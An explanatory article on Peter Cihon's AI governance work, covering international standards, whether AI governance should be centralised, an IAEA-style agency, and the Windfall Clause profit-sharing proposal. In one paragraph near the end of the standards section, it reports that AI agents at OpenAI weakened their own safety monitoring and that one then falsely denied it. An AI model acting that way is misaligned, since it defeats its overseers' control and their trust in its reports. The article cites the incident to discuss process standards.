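# Peter Cihon's influence and the reception of their AI governance research

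## Who Peter Cihon is, and the case for international AI standards

Peter Cihon is a policy researcher and adviser who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use it. He has a bachelor's degree from Williams College and a master's in technology policy from Cambridge, and he began his career studying internet access in South Asia. In 2019 he was a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He later led AI and cybersecurity policy at GitHub, the code-hosting company, and advised the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to his TechCongress biography, *Peter Cihon*.

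He then moved into government as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards. In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) listed him as the contact. He also co-wrote *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published that spring. This is the latest public evidence of his work at the agency, and it does not show whether he still holds the post at the end of 2026.

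He is known mainly for four works. He wrote one alone, a report on international AI standards, and co-wrote the other three: a paper on whether a single institution should govern AI internationally, a proposal that AI firms pledge part of any enormous future profits, and a study of how AI companies make decisions and to whom they answer.

| Work | Year | Authors | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Standards for AI Governance* | 2019 | Cihon | Future of Humanity Institute technical report |
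| *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* | 2020 | Cihon, Maas, Kemp | AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society |
| *The Windfall Clause* | 2020 | O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel, Flynn, Leung, Dafoe | AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society |
| *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* | 2021 | Cihon, Schuett, Baum | *Information* |

Such work can have influence in several ways, each needing its own evidence. A citation shows that a later author knew of the work, but often the author only wanted a reference for a general point. The influence is greater when someone uses the work's framework to sort cases or reach a conclusion. Adoption means that a firm, a standards body or a government did what the work proposed. Crediting the work for that still requires some evidence of a connection, because several people often propose the same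 thing at about the same time.

### Network standards and enforced standards

International standards bodies bring experts together to agree on technical or management rules for use across countries. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) focuses on two of them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) through a joint committee called SC 42. IEEE is a professional association of engineers that also develops standards. Cihon feared that countries competing for AI industry would loosen their rules and that laboratories racing each other would neglect safety. He wrote that a specialised treaty organisation might suit the problem well, but that ISO and IEEE already exist and have experience bringing experts to agreement. He also hoped standards would build trust between rivals, since a laboratory that credibly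 commits to a standard reveals something about its practices without publishing its research.

His typology sorts standards by the incentive to follow them and by what they cover. Firms follow a network standard because they gain from doing what others do. A phone that can call only phones of the same model, for example, is not worth much. Someone has to write the standard, but nobody has to enforce it. An enforced standard requires a firm to do something that mostly benefits others, such as paying to reduce a factory's pollution, so the firm has reason to ignore it unless someone checks. Either kind can cover a product or a process, meaning how an organisation works.

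| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi connection protocols (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| **Enforced** | CE safety marking for goods sold in the European Economic Area | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

Cihon likened the enforced row to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two AI laboratories can run a safety procedure that costs it 3 and gives each laboratory a benefit of 2. If both run the procedure, each nets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one runs it, that laboratory gets −1 and the other gets 2. Skipping the procedure leaves a laboratory 1 better off whatever its rival does, so both skip it and get 0.

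If a reward that only certified laboratories can claim, such as a government contract, is worth more than 1, complying is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is why certification matters to Cihon. Certification is a formal statement, often by a third party, that an organisation meets a standard. A regulator can also make complying the better choice by penalising laboratories that don't.

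Cihon's main prediction is that the market rewards good practice less the further that practice is from anything a customer buys. Buyers can ask for a robust product, but they don't buy a laboratory's research practices, so he wrote that a safety standard for basic AI research "is unlikely to develop without concerted effort from the AI community." He suggested starting with a checklist on which researchers would record a precise specification, their measures for robustness and their methods of assurance before beginning work. Later versions could sort projects by risk and require certification, perhaps with real-time monitoring of researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware.

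### How voluntary standards come to bind

Firms can formally decline to follow an ISO standard, but much of the 2019 report is about how other institutions remove that choice.

Trade law is one way to get countries to adopt international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges member states to use them in their own rules where suitable ones exist. Cihon acknowledged that this might do little for AI safety. The agreement does not force a country to regulate, and it lets a country depart from a standard for urgent reasons of safety or national security. A 2015 tally lists about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and only six disputes. The agreement also covers only products and the processes tied to them, so it does not apply to basic research.

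Legislators can write a standard directly into national law, and Cihon's examples of countries that do so include Brazil and South Korea. Governments can also require standards when they buy goods and services. A project manager at the US Department of Defense, for example, may cite a standard in a request for proposals, include it in the contract and then hold the contractor to it.

Multinational companies do something similar to their suppliers. A company that must meet a standard in one large market may find it cheaper to meet it everywhere. It then has a motive to lobby other governments for the same rule, so that local competitors bear the same cost. DuPont, for example, pressed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them. The mechanism may work less well for AI. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, point out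 that developers sell general-purpose models to customers in every sector, so few buyers are big enough to dictate terms as a dominant retailer can.

Cihon's best example in support of enforced standards is ISO 14001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its effect on the environment. Organisations held over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017. Certifying a single facility can cost more than $100,000, and no single law required all these firms to do it. They did so largely to look better to environmental regulators. The standard did most to spread good practice among middling firms that did not market themselves as green. Cihon acknowledged that it did not solve the larger environmental problems, and he told readers to expect AI standards likewise to spread known good practice widely, at some cost to firms, without being a complete solution.

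The numbers also measure certificates rather than pollution avoided. One reader raised this point in a comment on Cihon's *Supporting global coordination in AI development* (2019), the forum post that announced the report, asking for a case in which international standards had prevented a good deal of harm at a reasonable cost. Another reader, who had worked on energy efficiency standards, suggested the US Energy Star programme. Energy Star is a fair example of a standard spreading abroad, but nobody in the exchange gave figures for the harm it prevented.

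Cihon returned to enforcement in 2021 in *AI Certification*, written with Moritz Kleinaltenkamp, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum. Outsiders cannot easily see whether a developer follows its ethical principles, and an accurate certificate can give them that information. The paper warns that firms may display a certificate without changing what they do, or may comply with a scheme that still misses its goal. Its survey of existing schemes found that they certified systems, individuals and organisations but neglected management processes.

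### Who has used the report

Cihon himself was the first to use his report. In June 2019, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) sent NIST joint advice on a federal plan for AI standards, listing Cihon first among the contacts. The submission cites his report for the claim that fundamental research needs standards for which there is no market demand, and it proposes his checklist.

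Two months later NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) described AI safety standards as being in their "formative stages" and called for research to support them, which is close to what the three centres had written. But this was a fairly common opinion, and NIST had collected views from across industry and academia. The submission had also asked NIST to mention explicitly the work at ISO/IEC and IEEE, but NIST deliberately singled out no standards body for priority.

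Later authors mostly cite the report without applying its framework. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a paper on the government bodies that test advanced AI, quotes Cihon's complaint that standards work had centred on market efficiency and ethics and might miss a culture of responsible deployment. It also thanks him for his advice. But it takes its classification of standards, which has five categories based on purpose, from Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann.

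Roberts and Ziosi cite Cihon for the general claim that standards can help govern AI, but they take their typology from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Cihon's distinction between network and enforced standards was also based on Abbott and Snidal's 2001 article. So Cihon's report has become a standard reference for this claim, but researchers have made much less use of its analysis in their own work.

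### Slow standards and the European delay

In July 2019, Cihon called standards an agile tool in the United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance*. He wrote that a standard normally takes no more than four years from start to publication, whereas the OECD's privacy principles took nearly forty to gain any force. Four years is still slow for AI. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, give 18 to 36 months for an ISO standard, and one interviewee thought a newcomer would need over 18 months just to become comfortable with the procedure.

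The delay matters less for some standards than for others. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. A standard like this can remain applicable through several generations of models because it governs responsibilities and reviews and leaves the choice of technical test open. It also fills the gap that the 2021 certification paper found. Anthropic and the IT company Infosys are among its early users, but the interviewees described it as an exception and said that adoption of international AI standards is generally low. Certification applies to the management system and cannot show that a particular model is safe. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar bodies should standardise established practices and leave the newest technical problems to faster groups, such as industry consortia and AI safety institutes.

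The European Union went further than anyone in giving standards legal weight. Under its AI Act, a firm that follows the standards of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. This applies Cihon's national-law route across the EU. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who had co-written a much-cited article on AI standards in 2017, had grown warier of them by January 2023. Bryson (2023), in *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)*, recommended an article by Hadrien Pouget, who warned in its title that the Act was "barreling toward" standards that did not exist.

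Pouget was right. The European Commission wanted the standards by spring 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed the date. The Act's duties for high-risk systems had been due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it gave the missing standards as a main reason. It also cited the late appointment of national authorities, and the proposal was part of a wider drive to cut compliance costs for business. The late standards therefore contributed to the postponement but probably would not have been enough to cause it alone. Cihon had presented the link between law and standards as a way to give standards force, but in Europe the link also meant that late standards helped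 delay the law.

### Who writes the standards, and what they can decide

In 2019 the leading AI laboratories were largely missing from standards work. Cihon found that, of these laboratories, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. By 2025, according to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, some big technology companies had great influence, while OpenAI and several other advanced developers were largely absent. Civil society groups, small firms and poorer countries struggled to take part. One interviewee contrasted well-paid corporate specialists, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society experts, who can barely find five hours.

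Cihon had recommended that laboratories get involved in setting standards. To show what a motivated company could achieve, he described how Microsoft placed experts on several national committees while it was turning its Open XML document format into an ISO standard. Roberts and Ziosi describe the same tactic as a weakness of the system, because each country has one vote at ISO and a multinational can influence many countries' votes. Both accounts are right about how companies can gain influence. More engagement by the laboratories would bring in knowledge that the committees lack, but without money for other participants it would also strengthen the firms that the standards are meant to restrain.

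Another limit of international standards concerns fairness. Cihon praised standards bodies for settling disputes by technical argument, though he added in a footnote that technical reasoning can support several versions of a standard, each with different winners. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate for a protected group below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. For example, an employer that accepts half of male applicants should accept at least 40 percent of female applicants. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that deploying a standard built on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

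In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?*, Pouget makes the broader point that governments differ even over physical safety, and more so over social questions. *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, a 2021 policy brief from the European think tank interface, had already warned that standards bodies cannot fill gaps left by political institutions. A committee can agree on how to measure a disparity, but legislators have to decide how much disparity to permit. They also have to decide how much risk to accept from a powerful model, so Cihon's safety standards have the same problem.

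### CAISI, and the prediction after seven years

Standards are now a large part of the work at Cihon's agency. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, set out CAISI's programme for AI agents, systems that act on their own. The programme supports industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. Riggs and colleagues report that respondents to the earlier request for information widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these hold back adoption.

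Cihon's 2019 advice that the United States engage in international standards fits this programme, but the purpose has shifted. He wrote then about trust between rival states and caution in research, whereas NIST (2026) lists among CAISI's aims spreading AI through the US economy, fostering an international environment that favours American AI, and tracking competition with China. Much of the agent programme would fall in the network row of his table, where firms already want a standard. His post at CAISI shows that the agency wanted someone who knows standards, but establishing that the 2019 report shaped its policy would take a document or an official connecting the two.

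The case for standards is harder to make for safety during AI development. Some critics expect safety standards to slow down careful developers while reckless ones ignore them. Cihon accepted part of this in his United Nations University article, where he wrote that malicious actors could disregard a standard that nobody enforces. The two-laboratory calculation supports the critics as long as complying brings no reward. A large enough reward or penalty would answer the objection for any firm that needs customers or a licence, but not for a group that neither rewards nor penalties can reach.

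ABC News (October 2026), in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", reported two cases in which agents at OpenAI took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. Unlike a standard for finished products, a process standard could cover failures inside a developer's own systems, for instance by requiring that no agent be able to change the systems that monitor it. Nobody can say whether such a standard would have prevented these cases.

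Formal work on such a standard has begun. In June, the American National Standards Institute's announcement *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants to a US project on the distinct risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, including cyber and biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, backs the project. Getting to this point took seven years and an organised push by the industry, as Cihon had predicted, but his proviso about "concerted effort" makes the prediction hard to refute, since almost any new standard can count as the product of one. Only a research safety standard that spread through customer demand alone would clearly contradict him, and none has appeared. The new project covers risk management in general, and it is unclear whether it will extend to research. The announcement also provides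 for no auditors or penalties, which a standard of this kind will need, according to Cihon's analysis.

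## Whether AI should have one world body or many

Cihon took the existing standards bodies as given in the 2019 report. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of international agreements to address a wider question: whether governments should put AI under one international institution, as they largely did with trade, or under many, as they did with the environment. Maas was then a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The three contributed equally and listed their names in random order. A longer version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, appeared the same year in the journal *Global Policy*.

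They define centralisation as the degree to which a single institution governs a set of international AI issues. Fragmentation is a patchwork of bodies that work on the same issue but differ in scope, members and rules. Most fields lie between the two extremes.

In 2019 all three authors signed a submission to the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Their paper describes the submission as a call for "specialised, centralised intergovernmental agencies". In the 2020 paper they recommend no such agencies and do not explain the difference.

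### Six considerations and their historical cases

A central body can be powerful, which is an argument for centralisation. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. No environmental body has comparable authority over the others. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons for decades, and these turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. But anyone who wanted trade measures in those environmental treaties would see the WTO's power as a drawback.

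Centralisation would also make participation more efficient. Governments have signed hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements, each with its own meetings, reports and secretariat, and poorer countries struggle to keep up. Cihon and co-authors saw the same problem starting in AI. Civil society groups had to follow simultaneous meetings around the world, and each organisation had to hire its own machine learning experts, who are scarce.

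Slowness counts against a central body. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The number of parties explains only part of the difference, since the Uruguay Round also dealt with services and intellectual property and created the WTO itself. But 91 months is a long time in AI. At that pace, negotiations that opened when the paper appeared, in February 2020, would end in September 2027.

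A central body may also be brittle once it exists, either unable to adapt or open to capture by outside interests. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own procedures in the 1990s, and critics accused the World Health Organization of giving companies undue influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. Capture is a weaker argument against centralisation than rigidity is. A lobbyist can influence a single body more cheaply, but the authors acknowledge that rich companies and states can also send people to every meeting of a fragmented system, while smaller groups cannot.

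The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules is another argument against centralisation. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. This weakened the agreement for every other country, and the United States still left. Separate, smaller agreements can sometimes bring in a major power that would refuse a comprehensive one.

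Forum shopping, in which states choose, leave or create international bodies to get the outcome they prefer, can help or hurt. Developed countries moved intellectual property in trade from a UN conference to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But when talks on landmines under a UN weapons convention stalled, campaigners and sympathetic governments changed forums and negotiated the Ottawa Treaty, which banned the mines. A central body would make both kinds of forum shopping harder.

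A single body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves. For example, GATT and many smaller trade treaties merged into the WTO, though this took decades.

### What the authors concluded, and what they left open

The first conclusion is that design matters more than whether there is one body or many. A well-designed institution for a coherent set of issues could do good, but locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Governments would have spent their attention and money on it, and its failure could discredit better proposals.

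The second conclusion is that fragmentation would probably persist and that someone should monitor it. The authors suggested three questions:

- **Conflict:** do the principles and rules of different bodies contradict each other?
- **Coordination:** are the bodies taking steps to complement each other?
- **Catalyst:** are they filling gaps in governance without a central authority telling them to?

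They proposed to answer these questions by surveying experts, analysing the links between institutions, and using software to compare the institutions' documents. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory or a UN coordinating board could review the results regularly. However, they set no threshold for how much conflict would justify a central body.

The first conclusion is hard to test because the authors are "agnostic on the specifics", so a central body's success or failure can always be attributed to its design. They defended this on the grounds that few concrete proposals existed yet, and asked for research on design once more appeared. They named some features that help an institution adapt, such as expiry dates, periodic renegotiation and a modular structure that members can extend, but left open which AI issues a central body should cover.

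Trade and the environment are also doubtful guides to a technology that changes within months and might cause sudden, irreversible harm. The speed of AI strengthens the authors' warning about slow institutions. But one argument for fragmentation, that many bodies can try different rules and learn from the results, is weaker for AI because a catastrophe may leave no chance to learn. *Fragmentation and the Future* partly meets the objection by adding security agreements to the history and applying the trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

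### An IAEA for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards for nuclear material, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a similar oversight body for AI in a 2023 blog post, *Governance of superintelligence*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often used the IAEA as a model.

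Haydn Belfield, who had signed the 2019 submission with Cihon, Maas and Kemp, made a detailed case for one world body in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The agency he proposed would set safety standards for the most advanced models, monitor compliance, and spread access to the technology and its benefits. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes and eventually inspect data centres.

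Critics answer that inspectors cannot find software the way they find uranium. Belfield replies by pointing to "the sheer physicality, scarcity and cost of frontier AI training". Developers need enormous data centres and advanced chips. Many of the steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide, while each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He would therefore add a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with regulation certified by the agency could import the chips.

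He answers the objection that governments disagree about the risks by arguing that safety tests will produce the missing evidence. He also rejects the view that the IAEA has failed. It began with limited safeguards for research and small power reactors, and now has 178 member states and carries out intrusive inspections.

His proposal assumes that the best models will keep needing ever more computing power. Belfield writes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or if developers could spread training across many sites. Hatz reports that controls on chips also do little to stop people from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once a developer has released them.

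The table below applies the six considerations to an agency like Belfield's. The middle column gives the general judgement of Cihon and his co-authors. The right-hand column applies their framework to such an agency, which they did not do themselves.

| Consideration | The 2020 paper on centralisation | Application to an IAEA for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | In favour | Strong if the agency controls access to chips, weak if it can only publish findings |
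| Efficient participation | In favour | Countries without their own testing institutes could rely on shared experts |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | Serious, because a mandate based on computing power could go out of date while states negotiate |
| Membership and strict rules | Against | Serious, because inspections ask most of the states that lead in AI |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | A developer could move to a country outside the agency, unless that country cannot buy chips |
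| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Good for safety testing, but other bodies would still handle issues such as labour and privacy |

Most of the entries depend on whether the agency controls chips. That control would let it influence states and make it hard to evade, while an agency without it would have most of the disadvantages of centralisation and few of the benefits. The IAEA's growth shows that an institution can combine wide membership with strict rules, but it also supports the warning about slowness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts that governments created the IAEA in 1957 and strengthened its role only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The paper also describes a 2025 proposal by a writer named Robinson for the United States and China to start negotiating immediately and establish a first version of an AI agency by 2028, which would be much faster than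 the IAEA's development.

### How later researchers used the framework

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, cite the *Global Policy* version of the paper four times, for arguments on both sides. Two are against fragmentation, under which countries and companies can follow different rules and civil society groups cannot afford to attend every forum. The other two are that central mandates are often brittle and that a looser system can adapt and include more kinds of participants.

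They then take a position that Cihon, Maas and Kemp had avoided. They reject an IAEA for AI as unworkable and recommend strengthening the existing "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Some of their arguments come from the 2020 paper, but they judge the options by legitimacy, a test of their own.

Their survey also partly answers the three monitoring questions, although they relied on reading the record and did not survey experts. On conflict, all G20 members endorse fairness in AI, but the EU moved to ban facial recognition technologies while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity. On coordination, the G7 drew on work by the OECD, but most bodies worked separately. On gaps, fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to put the policy tools into practice.

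Hatz cites the 2020 paper as an example of research that compares several fields and as a source for the view that AI governance may develop as a regime complex. That view spread slowly, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that few analysts had explicitly framed AI governance this way.

Maas's later work has been at least as visible. Roberts and colleagues, Hatz, and Belfield all cite his 2023 literature review of proposed AI institutions, written with José Jaime Villalobos. Belfield's list of earlier discussions of an IAEA for AI includes the review but understandably omits the 2020 paper, which never discusses the IAEA, though Belfield had commented on a draft of it. Maas has since written a book on the subject. According to LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, the book argues that many approaches to governing AI will prove too static unless they adapt to changes in technology,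 law and politics, which extends the 2020 paper's concern about brittle institutions.

Other researchers have worked on the design questions that the paper left open. Hatz places *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) among the proposals that combine functions from several existing organisations. In the same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the organisation would check whether the country's system was good enough. Belfield contrasts this with his own proposed agency, which would monitor companies and data centres directly. Certifying jurisdictions requires less of governments and may therefore attract more members, but the organisation would depend on national regulators to discover violations. Both proposals address the trade-off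 between wide membership and strict rules, but this is a general problem of treaties, so they need not owe anything to the 2020 paper.

### The United Nations and the great powers

The UN has so far added to the patchwork of AI governance bodies. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, and that all 193 member states committed to more cooperation in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement, tasks that fall far short of inspecting data centres.

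Cihon is personally linked to this work through the 2019 submission and his later advice to Guterres's advisory body, so some people at the UN probably knew his views. These links do not show that the paper shaped what the UN built.

By September 2026, AI had become a leading subject at the General Assembly, where 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, up from five speeches four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). On September 23, AI executives and scientists briefed the Security Council. Altman asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for systems that would let states verify each other's commitments. The scientist Yoshua Bengio called for licensing of the most advanced AI (Stanciuc,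 *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). An IAEA for AI would do most of these jobs, but Xinhua's account contains no call for a single agency to do them.

Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree by next year on a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

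The United States is the main obstacle to global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. China instead called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

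This supports the objection that great-power politics matters more than structure. The 2020 paper concedes the point: "The problem may not be structural, but geopolitical." It notes that the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO all had American support, and so may owe their strength more to the United States than to their design. There was also a recent example in AI, when the United States blocked a 2018 Canadian and French proposal for an international panel on AI at the G7, and the negotiations moved to the OECD.

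Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, makes the same argument using the naval arms race after the First World War. Good arguments for stopping the race had no effect for years. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible only when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. Nuclear history supports this argument too. In Hatz's account, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

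Cihon, Maas and Kemp argued that separate agreements could draw in major powers that would refuse a comprehensive package. The United States later made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents while rejecting global governance, which fits that argument better than anything else in the 2026 debates. The Center on International Cooperation lists the deal alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes.

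## The Windfall Clause and sharing the profits of AI

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign contracts now, promising to donate a large share of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. Companies could do this without waiting for governments, which cannot agree on who should oversee AI and are unlikely to agree soon on how to share its profits. Cullen O'Keefe led the work, and Cihon was one of five co-authors.

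The name and basic idea of the Windfall Clause came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he suggested that a firm could promise to share with humanity all profits above some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise would cost almost nothing when signed, because the firm would almost certainly never earn that much. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but were unsure whether directors could legally give away so much of their shareholders' money. O'Keefe took up that question as an intern in 2018, as he recalled in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). He concluded that they could, and the project developed from that work.

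### How the clause would work

O'Keefe and colleagues count a company's annual profits as a windfall when they reach about 1 percent of gross world product, the combined output of every country. Today that is over $1 trillion a year before tax. They found no company in history that had earned that much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, and only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was above 0.1 percent.

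Measuring profits against world output keeps the threshold meaningful if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. A trillion dollars would be a less remarkable profit in an economy ten times as large.

The donated share rises in brackets, as income tax does, and each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. "The Windfall Clause" offers its rates as an illustration, not a firm proposal. Its example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is assumed to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

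| Profits as a share of world output | Share donated | Profits in this bracket | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10–100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5,000 billion** | **$488 billion** |

The company's marginal rate, the share it donates from one more dollar of profit, is 20 percent. Its average rate is only 9.8 percent, because more than half of its profits fall in the lower brackets. Even with a top rate of 50 percent, no company would donate half of its total profits, and one that earned exactly 10 percent of world output would donate 18 percent.

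Total donations rise without a sudden jump, so the company always keeps more by earning more. The small payments in the second bracket begin well before a windfall, which would test the arrangement while little money was at stake and make it harder for the company to claim later that it had never meant to be bound.

*The Windfall Clause* leaves open who would receive the money but sketches three options. Expert managers could make grants to the projects that do most for human welfare. A trust could hold the money with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary. A fund could pay teams to apply AI to the UN's development goals. Whichever body received the money would be a party to the contract, with a legal right to the payments.

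### Why a company might sign early

The case for signing depends on companies doing so before anyone knows which of them will win, when each has only a small chance of ever paying but the benefits to its reputation begin at once. O'Keefe and colleagues expected a signatory to recruit socially conscious researchers more easily and to face less political pressure. One precedent they cite is a Belgian mining company that made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

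The legal argument also relies on the clause's low expected cost. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judge a director's decision by what was reasonable at the time. The paper compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. He later gained over $5.3 billion from them before tax, but they were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them.

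"The Windfall Clause" estimated the cost to a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments at 10 percent a year, it valued the promise at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Its formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, while the usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion. The estimate depends even more on the assumed 1 percent chance. At 20 percent, the expected cost would be over $21 billion by the usual method.

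Cihon and co-authors acknowledge that the companies most willing to sign are therefore those least likely to pay. They conclude that "the clock is ticking", because a company has much less reason to sign once it has a clear prospect of a windfall.

### Objections and replies

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that a company with trillions at stake would pay almost anything to escape the clause. He calculated that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid a single year's payment. Even a lavish budget for drafting the clause might be $10 million. His figures fit a clause like Bostrom's, under which the company gives away everything above a trillion dollars. Under the 2020 brackets, with world output at about $85 trillion, the company would owe about $2.8 trillion. That is 280,000 times the drafting budget, so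 his objection still holds.

O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated some of the loopholes. The clause could count the profits of subsidiaries, and if the company sold its AI to another firm, the proceeds would themselves count as profit. The contract could also make the company pay the legal fees of whoever was owed the money, so that they could afford to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues also argued that legal spending has diminishing returns, since extra lawyers cannot change the facts or the judge. But they admitted that the clause cannot fully prevent a company this rich from bribing or threatening judges and lawmakers.

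A former investment analyst objected that the clause would deter useful investment. Suppose a project returns 20 percent before tax. If the company pays 25 percent of the profit in tax and donates another 50 percent, the return falls to 5 percent, probably too little to attract investors. This calculation is correct if both rates apply to pre-tax profits, as the 2020 definition implies, and the company cannot deduct the donation from its taxable income. If the company instead donates half of what remains after tax, the return is 7.5 percent (20 × 0.75 × 0.5).

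Either way, the example applies only to a company that earns more than a tenth of world output. The same project would return 11 or 12 percent in the 20 percent bracket, compared with 15 percent without the clause. The authors argued that windfall profits are too unlikely to affect investment much today, and that in a world with such profits, sharing them would matter more than encouraging further innovation. The second argument is weak, because a company of that size would be making a large part of the world's investments. O'Keefe later agreed that lost innovation was a real drawback, though he thought the benefits probably outweighed it.

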